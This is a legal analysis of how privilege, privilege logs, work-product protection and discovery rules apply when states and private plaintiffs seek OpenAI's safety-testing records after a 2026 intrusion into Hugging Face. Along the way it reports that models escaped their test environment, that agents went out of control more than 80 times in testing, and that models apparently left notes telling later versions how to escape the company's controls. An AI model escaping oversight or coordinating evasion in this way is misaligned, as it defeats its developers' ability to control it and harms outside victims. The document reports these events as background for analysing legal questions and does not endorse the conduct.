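A company can't protect a fact by telling it to a lawyer. In the 1970s the general counsel of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, sent managers a confidential questionnaire about suspected bribes to foreign officials, and the Internal Revenue Service demanded the answers. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court let the company withhold them, but noted that the agency could ask the managers the same questions itself. OpenAI would likewise have to tell Alabama when its monitors raised an alert, even if its lawyers first learned this in a privileged interview.

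An authority can defeat an established privilege by showing that the client used its lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. A judge may read the document privately to decide whether that happened, but under *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the authority must first offer evidence that would give a reasonable person a good-faith belief that the document may reveal such misuse of legal help. Alleging that OpenAI misled consumers would not be enough without some sign that legal advice had furthered the deception.

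### What a privilege log must contain

A privilege log lists the documents a company has withheld and why. In instruction 8 of its subpoena to OpenAI, the Alabama Attorney General's Office requires a number for each document, its type and date, a brief description of its subject, and the names and titles of its author, anyone who helped prepare it and everyone who received it. OpenAI must also name the privilege it claims and explain the basis. If blacking out the privileged part would protect it, OpenAI must hand over the rest.

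An entry such as "memo about incident, privileged" would fail this test. An adequate entry might describe, to take an invented example, a memorandum of 30 July 2026 from a named security engineer to a named in-house lawyer about how the models reached the internet, which the lawyer had requested to advise on the company's duty to notify victims. Alabama could use that description to decide whether to challenge the privilege claim. If it did, OpenAI would need a sworn statement from the lawyer or the engineer.

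The formatting appendix to Alabama's subpoena forbids OpenAI to mask any part of a document, which contradicts instruction 8, but the lawyers could resolve that by email. The continuing duty to supplement answers is a larger problem. Read literally, it would require OpenAI to log every message to its outside lawyers about the subpoena itself. Parties usually agree not to log communications made after the date of the demand.

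A company that neglects its privilege log may lose the privilege. In *Burlington Northern v. District Court* (2005), the Ninth Circuit left in place an order finding that a company had waived privilege by filing its log five months late.

### Reports written after an incident

Courts have worked out the rules for incident reports mostly in lawsuits over data breaches. In 2015 the bank Capital One signed a contract with the security firm Mandiant so that it could respond quickly to an attack. A January 2019 work order covered incident response, log and malware analysis, help with repairs and a final report. The bank confirmed a breach that July and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Four days later all three signed a letter under which Mandiant would do the same kinds of work, but at the lawyers' direction, and would send its report to them first.

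Customers who sued Capital One over a data breach asked for the report on it, and Judge Anthony Trenga of a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to produce it (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, 2020). He applied a two-part test for work product. First, litigation must have been a real likelihood when the firm wrote the report, which nobody disputed. Second, the bank had to prove that the report would not have existed in essentially the same form without the litigation. It failed because its earlier contract with the firm already called for the same services.

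Other facts confirmed that the bank needed the report for ordinary business reasons. It paid Mandiant first from a retainer it classed as a "business critical" expense and then from its cybersecurity budget, and it relabelled the later payments as legal costs. About 50 employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's accountant received copies. According to Faegre Drinker's *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel*, the magistrate judge who first heard the dispute noted that this distribution did not necessarily waive the protection, but thought it showed why the bank had wanted the report.

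Companies do better when they claim attorney-client privilege for an investigation that their lawyers ran. Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR), a defence contractor, had investigated claims that it inflated costs and accepted kickbacks in wartime Iraq, and a former employee who was suing it wanted the results. The trial judge ordered KBR to hand them over because defence regulations required such investigations, so KBR would have investigated even if it had not wanted legal advice. In the D.C. Circuit's *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014), Judge Brett Kavanaugh rejected that reasoning. A company may investigate both to obey a regulation and to get legal advice, and the privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes". The privilege still applied even though non-lawyers had conducted many of the interviews, because they worked for the company's law department.

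The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, took a similarly generous view in October 2025. FirstEnergy, an electricity company, had hired lawyers to investigate after federal charges against an Ohio politician implicated it in bribery, and its shareholders wanted the findings. Goldstein and Kutcher (2025) explain in *6th Circuit FirstEnergy Ruling Protects Key Legal Privileges* that the trial judge thought the company mainly wanted to satisfy its auditor and decide which executives to dismiss. According to Heller, Ongun and colleagues (2025) in *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations*, the appeals court found instead that the threat of legal and regulatory action had caused the investigations, and that using the advice for business decisions afterwards did not change this.

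| | Capital One | KBR | FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection claimed | Work product | Attorney-client privilege | Both |
| Who did the work | Security firm already under contract, redirected through outside lawyers | In-house law department and its agents | Outside lawyers |
| Who learned the results | About 50 staff, the board, four regulators, the accountant | Law department; staff told not to discuss their interviews | Auditor received only bare conclusions |
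| Would it have happened anyway? | Yes, under the earlier contract | Quite possibly, since regulations required it | No |
| Result | Bank had to produce the report | Company could withhold the records | Company could withhold the records |

KBR's generous test is unlikely to protect a technical report by an outside firm. In *Wengui v. Clark Hill* (2021), Judge James Boasberg, whose court in Washington is bound by D.C. Circuit decisions such as KBR, ordered a law firm that had been hacked to produce such a report. He concluded that the firm had wanted the consultant's skill in cybersecurity, not help in understanding legal advice. The Ninth Circuit's test may be less generous than KBR's. In *In re Grand Jury* (2021), the court looked to the primary purpose of a communication and left open whether one significant purpose among several could be enough.

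OpenAI could easily show that it expected litigation soon after the July intrusion. By 4 August, 15 attorneys general had told it to preserve its records and warned that it might have broken the law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). It would have more difficulty showing that CrowdStrike, the security firm it hired, would not have written much the same report if no litigation had been expected. A company whose models have broken into someone else's systems has to find out how, whether or not anyone sues. OpenAI's spokesperson also told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the company had published "detailed technical and independent reports", and a report meant for publication is hard to describe as preparation for a lawsuit.

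OpenAI's best precedent on work product is the Ninth Circuit's *In re Grand Jury Subpoena* (2004). A paint company's lawyer had hired an environmental consultant during a federal investigation, and the company also needed the consultant's work to answer the Environmental Protection Agency's demands. The court still protected the files because the two purposes were too entangled to separate. Much would therefore depend on whether lawyers hired CrowdStrike, what its contract said and whether it had worked for OpenAI before. An incident report required by statute is probably not work product because, as the law firm Traub Lieberman notes, material prepared under regulatory requirements doesn't qualify.

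A developer can avoid much of the uncertainty by running two investigations. Its engineers would write an ordinary report, available to regulators, on the cause and the repairs, while a separate team would help the lawyers assess the company's liability. The retailer Target kept its lawyers' investigation of a 2013 data breach private this way. Clark Hill claimed to have done the same but could not show that its ordinary investigation had produced any findings.

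### Routine safety reviews

Most safety documentation is written before anything goes wrong, and not at a lawyer's request. Two OpenAI employees emailed senior managers to say that the company was not monitoring its models adequately during tests, according to New York Times reporting retold in Sözcü's *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi* (2026). Managers told staff to run the tests as fast as possible to avoid delaying releases. Unless the employees were seeking legal advice, the company has no attorney-client privilege in such emails, and copying a lawyer on them would not create it.

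Some companies have claimed a privilege for "self-critical analysis", which would protect frank internal safety reviews whether or not a lawyer took part. The privilege began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a dead patient's family sought the minutes of staff meetings about his care. The judge refused because doctors would criticise each other less openly if patients could read the minutes. Environmental Law Reporter (1995) compares the privilege to the evidence rule that keeps later repairs from being used to prove negligence, since both are meant to avoid punishing people for improving safety.

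A company that claims the privilege must prove four things (Snell & Wilmer, 2014). The information must come from the company's own critical self-analysis, the public must have a strong interest in the free flow of such information, disclosure must be likely to reduce that flow, and the company must have written the document in confidence and kept it confidential.

The Ninth Circuit refused to apply the privilege to routine reviews in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). Dowling, first mate of a cruise ship, injured his back when he slipped on the deck. He blamed oil leaking from a mooring-line fitting and asked for a year of minutes from the ship's safety committee. The company gave him heavily edited extracts about the fitting. The trial judge let it withhold the rest, and a jury found that the company had not been negligent. The appeals court ordered the company to produce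 the minutes and gave Dowling a new trial.

Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall reasoned that companies would keep reviewing safety even if opponents could read the results, because they want to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for danger. She doubted that such reviews were confidential, since there is little point in finding hazards on a ship and keeping them secret. She also thought the minutes could show whether the company had known of the leak, regarded it as dangerous and sent someone to fix it. Alabama is seeking similar information about OpenAI's test environment.

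Hall thought disclosure was more likely to discourage candour in investigations after an accident than in safety reviews before one. Some trial judges have protected the opinions in post-accident reports, though not the facts. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* gives the example of an Amtrak committee's analysis and recommendations after a workplace accident. So a developer's analysis of an incident has a slightly better claim to privilege than its test records from before the incident.

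Even that claim is weak against a government. Hall's opinion cites *FTC v. TRW* (1980), in which the D.C. Circuit held that the privilege did not apply when an agency, rather than a private litigant, sought the documents. California's courts do not recognise the privilege, because state law forbids judges to create new privileges.

### Whether disclosure discourages candid testing

The best argument for protecting safety reviews is that companies may avoid finding or recording problems if that knowledge can be used against them. The Alabama Act imposes civil penalties only for knowing violations, so a test that reveals a dangerous ability also creates evidence against the company that ran it. A developer worried about this might test less, or tell its staff to raise problems by phone. That would leave outsiders with fewer records and engineers with less to learn from.

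Hall's answer was that carmakers kept testing even after a memorandum weighing the cost of a safer design had exposed Ford to enormous damages. This is good evidence that companies don't abandon testing, but we can learn little from it about how frankly their engineers write. AI developers also have commercial reasons to test, since customers want to know what a model can do and how often it fails. They have weaker reasons to look hard for rare failures that customers would never notice, so they are most likely to cut back on those tests if they may have to disclose the results.

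But a developer that avoids knowledge also takes a risk. If it promises the public that it tests for dangerous abilities and then does so half-heartedly, the missing tests help prove deception. Staff also have a reason to put warnings in writing, to protect themselves. Neither Hall nor the trial judge she reversed cited any measurement of how disclosure affects candour, so the argument rests mostly on guesses about motives.

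The case for disclosure is stronger when the question is whether a company ignored a warning, because the internal record may be the only evidence. The argument that privilege encourages candour is stronger for future tests, but a judge who protected those tests would also have to protect a company that ignored its results. A legislature can draw finer distinctions, and Congress has done so in two other industries.

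### Protection for safety reports in aviation and medicine

US airlines analyse flight-recorder data for risky habits, such as landing too fast, and encourage pilots to report their own mistakes. Flight Safety Foundation's *Aviation Safety* (1998) examined early efforts to set up flight-data programmes. A 1996 statute bars the Federal Aviation Administration from publishing safety information that airlines give it voluntarily if publication would discourage them from sharing it. The agency's regulations also bar it from using the recorder data to punish airlines or pilots, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

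These rules restrict what the agency may do with the information, but don't clearly stop an accident victim from demanding the airline's own copy. In 1997, in a case over a crash in Colombia, a federal judge in Florida let American Airlines withhold pilots' reports under a qualified privilege. In 2008, in a case over a crash at Lexington, a Kentucky judge refused to recognise such a privilege because Congress could have created one and had not.

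Hospitals have much stronger protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of errors to an approved patient safety organisation, which studies reports from many hospitals. The analysis is then privileged against subpoenas from private litigants, states and federal agencies. Original medical records are not privileged, so a patient can still use them to prove what happened. In a criminal case, a judge may release the analysis after reading it privately and finding that it contains material evidence of a crime that isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

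Hospitals and patients have litigated whether the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act protects reports that a hospital had to write anyway. Florida's Supreme Court held in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017) that the Act did not cover incident reports required by state law. The Capital One dispute raised a similar question, but the Act doesn't require the hospital to have expected a lawsuit.

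Congress has passed no comparable law for AI developers. A law modelled on the 2005 Act would let Alabama obtain the logs of the July test and the staff emails from before it, but not an analysis OpenAI had prepared for an independent safety body. That limit would be reasonable if the logs were complete, but if they weren't, the state would be denied the analysis when it was the best substitute for them.

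### How a developer loses its protection

A company can waive privilege over a document by sharing it. Voluntarily showing a lawyer's advice to almost any outsider waives attorney-client privilege, but a company loses work-product protection only by disclosing the document to an adversary or to someone likely to pass it to one. Many federal courts require a company claiming attorney-client privilege to prove that it has not waived the privilege, but for work product they require the party seeking the document to prove waiver.

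A company usually waives little privilege by publishing an account of an incident. OpenAI's post about the July intrusion consists mainly of facts, which were not privileged. A company that publishes part of its lawyers' advice loses the privilege for that part, but not necessarily for the rest. In *In re von Bulow* (1987), a lawyer had described conversations with his client in a book, and the Second Circuit held that the waiver covered only the conversations he had published.

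The risk of waiving privilege is greater if the company relies on a privileged investigation in court. KBR mentioned its investigation in a motion, and the trial judge treated this as a waiver. But the D.C. Circuit reversed him in 2015, as Faegre Baker Daniels' *Appeals Court Decision Protects Attorney-Client Privilege in Internal Investigation* recounts. OpenAI can therefore say that it investigated thoroughly. However, if it argued at trial that the investigation had cleared its managers, it would probably have to produce the findings.

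Sharing findings with an outside evaluator such as METR or Redwood Research would probably end any attorney-client privilege in them, unless the evaluator was helping the lawyers give advice. Work-product protection could survive because an evaluator isn't an adversary. FirstEnergy kept its protection after telling its auditor the conclusions. However, an evaluator that is free to publish may pass the material to adversaries. A developer will therefore ask for confidentiality to keep its protection, which makes the evaluation less useful to everyone else. OpenAI has many possible adversaries. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Legal risks mount for OpenAI*, it has alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its models, and any of them might sue.

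A developer under several investigations may lose privilege over a report if it gives the report to one regulator in return for leniency. In the Ninth Circuit case *In re Pacific Pictures Corp* (2012), Marc Toberoff, a lawyer, was in business with the heirs of Superman's creators, who were fighting D.C. Comics over the character. A lawyer who had worked for him allegedly took confidential files, and someone sent them to D.C. Comics. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate. At his request, they sent him a grand jury subpoena for the files, with a letter promising not to give them to outsiders unless a law or court order required it. He handed them over without redactions, and D.C. Comics demanded the same documents. The court held that he had waived attorney-client privilege by voluntarily giving them to the government.

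The court held that he had waived the privilege against everyone. It rejected "selective waiver", a theory only one federal appeals court had ever accepted, under which a company can show a document to the government and still withhold it from others. The privilege exists to encourage frank talk with lawyers, and protecting later disclosures to prosecutors does not encourage it. The prosecutors' promise did not help him either, because it came after the advice was given and so could not have encouraged anyone to be frank at the time.

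Toberoff also argued that the subpoena had compelled him to disclose the documents. The court answered that a subpoena without a threat of contempt doesn't make disclosure involuntary, especially if the recipient could have claimed privilege but chose not to. Alabama's subpoena has no contempt clause and invites claims of privilege. If OpenAI gave Alabama a memorandum by its lawyers, a federal court in California would very probably let the FTC and private plaintiffs obtain it too, whatever Alabama had promised. The disclosure would very probably also waive work-product protection, because a state investigating the company is an adversary.

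Congress has made an exception for banks, which can show privileged material to their supervisors without waiving the privilege against others. For other companies, the safest route is an order under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which lets a federal judge declare that disclosure in a case before the court does not waive privilege in that case or any other. OpenAI could ask for such an order if the FTC went to court to enforce its demand, but could not get one just by reaching an agreement with the agency.

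No such order would keep facts out of a regulator's lawsuit. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state repeated this in its public complaint of 16 November, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). A developer that wants to cooperate can give every regulator the same logs, timelines and lists of repairs, and withhold its lawyers' memoranda by entering them on the privilege log.

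## Relevance and proportionality in private lawsuits

An attorney general can demand records to find out whether there are grounds to sue. Private parties, such as a newspaper or a dead user's family, generally have to file a lawsuit first, and can then demand only what bears on it. They do this through discovery, the pretrial exchange of documents, written answers and sworn testimony. In federal court, Rule 26(b)(1) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material that is not privileged, is relevant to a claim or defence, and is proportional to the needs of the case.

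The test of relevance and proportionality is stricter than the reasonable relevance standard that an investigator must meet. The judge measures relevance against the claims and defences in the lawsuit rather than an official's description of an inquiry. The judge also weighs the cost of producing the documents against the benefit, whereas the recipient of an investigative subpoena may get relief only if complying would seriously hinder its business.

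### What each side must show

Rule 26(b)(1) lists six factors for proportionality: the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, each side's access to the relevant information, each side's resources, how much the material would help resolve the issues, and whether the burden or expense of producing it outweighs its likely benefit. None has a fixed weight. In a lawsuit over a chatbot's part in a death, most of them favour the family, because the developer is rich and holds nearly all the information. Whether the burden or expense outweighs the benefit depends on what the family requests.

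Most of these factors date from 1983, but before 2015 judges used them to limit discovery that the rules otherwise allowed. A 2015 amendment made them part of the definition of what a party may obtain and added the factor about access. The amendment alarmed many lawyers. According to guidelines from the Duke Law Center for Judicial Studies (2015), the drafting committee received more than 2,000 comments, many about how vague the factors were.

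The committee responded to the worry about burdens in its official note, printed with the Federal Judicial Center's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. The requester does not have to address every proportionality factor, and the company can't refuse with a "boilerplate objection that it is not proportional". The requester should explain how the material bears on the issues, and the company should explain the cost, since it may be the only one that knows it.

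The committee did not specify which side loses if neither explanation persuades the judge, and courts have disagreed. In *Carr v. State Farm* (2015), a federal judge in Dallas kept the burden on the party resisting discovery, which must show specifically why a request is irrelevant or disproportionate. A few weeks later, in *Gilead Sciences v. Merck* (2016), a judge in San Jose wrote that the requester must show proportionality "before anything else". Many courts take a middle position, in which the requester must show relevance and the other side must then justify its objections. *Proportionality Today* (2016) cites a New Mexico judge who thought the amendment encouraged courts to "put their thumbs on the scale" for narrower discovery.

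The disagreement probably changes the outcome of few disputes. *Much Ado About Nothing*, a law-review study of class actions after the amendment, attributes many outcomes to ineffective lawyering. A company that files a sworn, detailed cost estimate will usually do well under either approach, and one that files nothing will do badly. Disputes over safety logs may be an exception, because often nobody can judge the logs' value without reading them.

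### From request to ruling

Suppose Hugging Face sued OpenAI in federal court over the July intrusion, under the computer-crime statute that lets victims sue, and copied request 16 from the Alabama Attorney General's subpoena to OpenAI. That request covers all materials relating "in any way" to any current or past evaluation that prompts OpenAI's models to pursue advanced hacking.

Rule 34 requires a party to describe with "reasonable particularity" the documents it wants. Request 16 has no start date, and Alabama's definition of "relating to" extends to anything relevant to the subject, so OpenAI would have a good objection. It would normally have 30 days to object. Since 2015, as the law firm Finnegan explains, a party has had to give specific grounds for an objection and state whether it is withholding anything on those grounds, so OpenAI couldn't just call the request overly broad and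 unduly burdensome. It might respond that it will produce the plans, approvals and results of every hacking test since January 2025, and is withholding the command logs of tests in which no model left its test environment.

The lawyers then have to confer, because Hugging Face could not file a motion to compel (a request that the judge order production) without certifying that it had tried in good faith to settle the dispute. These conferences often succeed because the company holding the records has to reveal how many it has and where it keeps them.

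If the talks failed, Hugging Face would have to explain in its motion how the other tests are relevant to its claim. Because the statute covers intentional access, Hugging Face would argue that earlier escapes show OpenAI knew what its models would do. That argument is good for tests before July in which a model escaped, but much weaker for tests in which nothing went wrong. OpenAI would answer with a declaration about cost. The judge would probably grant the motion in part. The losing side ordinarily pays the winner's legal costs for the motion unless it had reasonable grounds for its position, and the judge can divide the costs if each side wins something.

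A court can rule on a motion to compel quickly. In *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc* (2026), a case before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, two of Elon Musk's companies filed a motion to compel discovery on 5 January. OpenAI, also a defendant, responded on 16 January, and the court held a hearing on 21 January and issued its order the next day. In April, OpenAI and the Musk companies each filed a motion against the other in the same court.

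A magistrate judge, who handles pre-trial disputes, usually makes these rulings. The losing party has 14 days to object to the district judge, who can set the ruling aside only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law.

Plaintiffs may be able to obtain safety warnings that employees sent from personal accounts. A party must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control". In the New York copyright litigation, OpenAI argued that it had no control over its employees' direct messages on X, because California forbids employers to ask for access to employees' social media. According to SDNY Blog, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang still granted part of the New York Times' motion for those messages.

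### Protective orders and hard-to-reach data

A developer that has to hand over a document can ask the judge to restrict who sees it, but must show good cause under Rule 26(c). In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1986), a lawsuit over a smoker's illness and death, a federal appeals court held that "broad allegations of harm" without specific examples were not enough. In large cases, the parties usually agree on a blanket order that lets each side mark its own documents confidential. The side that marked a document then has to show good cause for it only if the other side challenges the marking.

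Material covered by such an order can still reach other lawsuits. In May 2026 the New York court ordered OpenAI to give the authors and news organisations suing it the testimony of three executives from Musk's California case, which concerned the company's conversion into a for-profit business, as Weld (2026) reports in *OpenAI Must Produce Musk Case Depos In NY Copyright MDL*. One family's lawyers are likely to ask for safety records that another family has already obtained.

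Under Rule 26(b)(2)(B), a party need not search sources of electronic data that it identifies as not reasonably accessible because of undue burden or cost. If the opponent files a motion, the party must prove that the sources are not reasonably accessible for that reason. The opponent can still get the data by showing good cause, and the judge may order the opponent to pay some of the cost.

OpenAI described a source of this kind in the copyright litigation. It compresses ChatGPT conversations and moves them to offline storage, where only a few details such as the date remain searchable. It would have to decompress billions of conversations to find every one that mentioned the New York Times. A developer might archive old evaluation logs in the same way, but it would have trouble calling them inaccessible if its own engineers retrieved them whenever they wanted to compare a new model with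 an old one.

### Subpoenas to outside evaluators

METR and Redwood Research, which assessed the July models' behaviour, would not be parties to a lawsuit over the intrusion, so a plaintiff would have to subpoena them under Rule 45. The plaintiff's lawyer must take reasonable steps to spare them undue burden or expense. An evaluator that objects in writing, normally within 14 days, need not produce anything until a judge orders it to, and the judge must then protect it from significant expense. Many judges also expect the plaintiff to seek the documents from the defendant first. OpenAI would have its own correspondence with METR, but probably not METR's internal notes.

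Rule 45 gives independent researchers some extra protection. A judge may quash or modify a subpoena for the findings of an expert whom neither side has retained, if the findings do not describe specific events in dispute and come from a study that no party requested. This could protect METR's general research on AI agents, but it would not protect the assessment of the July intrusion, because OpenAI arranged that assessment and it describes the events in dispute.

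Developers can also subpoena their critics. In Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including The Midas Project. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the company wanted to know about every former employee and congressional office his group had spoken to (Landymore, *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, questioned why the group had appeared around the time Musk sued. Johnston replied that it was 19 months old and had taken no money from Musk. He later said that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news coverage of the dispute, a kind of harm that the right to object to a subpoena does little to prevent.

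Former insiders can also receive subpoenas. In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, to produce a memo about another co-founder, Greg Brockman (MLex, *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says*, 2025). OpenAI's board had read the memo before dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Two weeks later, MLex reported that the district judge had upheld the order.

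### The 20 million ChatGPT logs

The best-documented dispute over an AI developer's stored records concerns users' conversations. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI in New York for copyright infringement, alleging in part that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2024 they asked for logs related to their content. Nobody could search the full archive, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. In a court brief, OpenAI (2025) says the publishers proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers asked the judge for 120 million before accepting 20 million.

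Both sides had reason to want a large sample. The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations involved their work, or 200 to 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. With 200 such conversations, the true rate can be estimated to within about 14 per cent. At the same rate, a sample of one million would contain only about ten, and the margin of error would exceed 60 per cent. Dangerous behaviour in evaluation logs may be just as rare, so a small random sample of those logs could easily contain none.

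OpenAI expected to search the 20 million conversations and hand over only the relevant ones. In October 2025 the publishers demanded all of them and filed a motion to compel. OpenAI objected that the users were not part of the lawsuit and had no chance to protect themselves. It was already de-identifying the conversations by removing names, contact details and identifying numbers, but a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status can still be private. OpenAI added that Wang had refused to make the Times produce its own staff's logs. It proposed searching the conversations for the publishers' work and studying the rest through data about them, without disclosing their text.

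On 7 November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. She wrote that OpenAI had failed to explain why de-identification and the existing protective order were inadequate. She noted that a judge in *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic* had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered to hand over that sample, so the judge there had never weighed the privacy of unwilling users.

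Wang refused to reconsider on 3 December and explained why all 20 million conversations were relevant. Those that reproduced articles were relevant to the publishers' claims, and the rest were relevant to OpenAI's defences because they showed what else people use ChatGPT for. She accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere, but found the burden minimal.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Magistrate Judge Wang's rulings on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (quoted in ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), an insider-trading case about disclosing wiretapped calls. Stein distinguished that case because ChatGPT's users had willingly given their words to the company, while people on a tapped phone line had not (Lee, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026).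 In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two further sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, with arrangements to de-identify them (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*, 2026).

Wang's reasoning on relevance is persuasive. If OpenAI defends itself by pointing to the many lawful uses of ChatGPT, its opponents need to see records of those uses. Similarly, if a developer answered a wrongful-death claim by saying its chatbot nearly always responds well to people in crisis, other users' conversations would become relevant. Wang's reasoning on privacy is weaker. A confession is just as private after the name is removed, so most of the protection comes from the order limiting who can read the logs. Stein reviewed that reasoning only for clear error, so his decision supports it less strongly than the headlines suggested. Evaluation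 logs would raise fewer privacy problems because most record tests rather than customer conversations, but the developer could still object that there are too many to produce or that they are confidential.

### Safety-testing records in the wrongful-death suits

No public ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to decide whether a chatbot maker must produce its internal safety-testing records in a wrongful-death lawsuit. Many of the families suing allege hasty or inadequate testing, which gives them reason to request these records, but most of their cases are recent and some have left the public courts.

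The largest group of lawsuits is in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court, which has coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the motion that led to this covered eight cases, five of them over deaths, including those of Adam Raine, who was 16, and a 17-year-old. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in these proceedings as a software-based service, not a product, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agreed, the product-liability claims could fail, and the families would have to tie their requests for test records to negligence or another surviving claim.

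California's discovery rules apply in its state courts. They define relevance more broadly than Rule 26 does, to include material reasonably likely to lead to admissible evidence. A party that moves to compel documents must still set out specific facts that show good cause. A family could probably do this for self-harm tests of the model their child used, but would have a much harder time with tests of its hacking ability.

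Federal rules will govern a lawsuit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his delusions. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg rejected OpenAI's attempt to avoid the suit on the ground that a related case was already in state court (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In another federal case, over the shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked for dismissal, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If that case goes ahead, this argument will make OpenAI's monitoring records relevant, because they would show what its systems had detected.

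Arbitration is one reason little is publicly known about Character.AI, a chatbot service that several families have sued. *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (MLex, 2025) reported that in April 2025 a federal judge sent some parents' claims to arbitration, where rulings are usually private. Doe (2025), a parent who testified to the US Senate under a pseudonym, accused the company of "fighting to keep our lawsuit out of public view". Discovery can also be hard on the families. Doe said the company had compelled her son to give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution. A judge can issue a protective order to postpone or limit such a deposition, but the family has to show good cause.

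The closest public rulings come from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In July 2025, Judge Hixson ordered the company to produce documents about Altman's brief dismissal because they were relevant to Musk's challenge to its restructuring (MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025)). He was willing to order disclosure of sensitive boardroom records when the claim depended on them, which helps families who want a few reports or warnings more than those who want millions of test logs.

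### When an attorney general sues

On 14 October 2026, Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Six of them had signed the August letter from 15 state attorneys general about the Hugging Face intrusion. A state that sues takes on the burden of proof and becomes a party, so OpenAI can demand documents from it, such as the consumer complaints it received or evidence that residents relied on the company's safety claims. The state can in turn ask the judge to compel answers and punish disobedience, without bringing a separate case to enforce a subpoena.

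The complaints now determine what is relevant. Most of the October allegations concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, especially children, which would justify requests for tests of how it responds to teenagers but hardly for the command logs of a hacking test. The states do have grounds for broader requests, though. They want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can show that they are aligned with human values, according to the Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. The complaints also cite cybersecurity incidents as evidence of poor risk management (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026)). OpenAI could ask the judges to postpone discovery about the remedy until a state has proved a violation, which would be a sensible compromise for research records but less so for records of the incidents.

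Florida, which sued in June, has a more direct claim to internal records. It alleges that OpenAI suppressed safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026)) and compressed the safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to beat a Google launch. OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, and Florida asked the judge to send it back. Seven weeks later she had not ruled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The choice of court affects discovery. In federal court, parties ordinarily cannot send requests until their lawyers have held a planning conference, while Arizona's rules, for example, require parties to disclose relevant documents without a request.

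Proportionality will rarely help OpenAI much against a state. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Oregon, which sued on 17 November, wants at least $2.035 billion. A few million dollars of document review looks modest compared with that amount.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, about seven weeks after subpoenaing it. The state complained that OpenAI had responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). It could have asked a court to enforce the subpoenas under the low standard for investigations. By suing, it took on the burden of proving that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper safeguards. But the July test is central to its complaint, so requests about that test will be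 plainly relevant.

A state that has sued may want to keep using investigative subpoenas because they avoid the proportionality test. OpenAI could object that the state was evading the limits of discovery, and whether that objection succeeds would depend on the state's statute. States that haven't sued don't face this objection, and they can share what they collect if their laws and any confidentiality terms allow it.

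Alabama was not among the October plaintiffs. If it sued only over what OpenAI told ChatGPT's customers, some of its sixteen requests would become harder to defend. Request 13 covers notes that models apparently left for future versions of themselves, with instructions for escaping the company's controls. Those notes are easy to connect to an investigation of how OpenAI supervises its models. In such a lawsuit, Alabama would have to allege that OpenAI had assured the public its models were under control, and argue that the notes show the assurance was false.

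## Requests for documents under the EU AI Act

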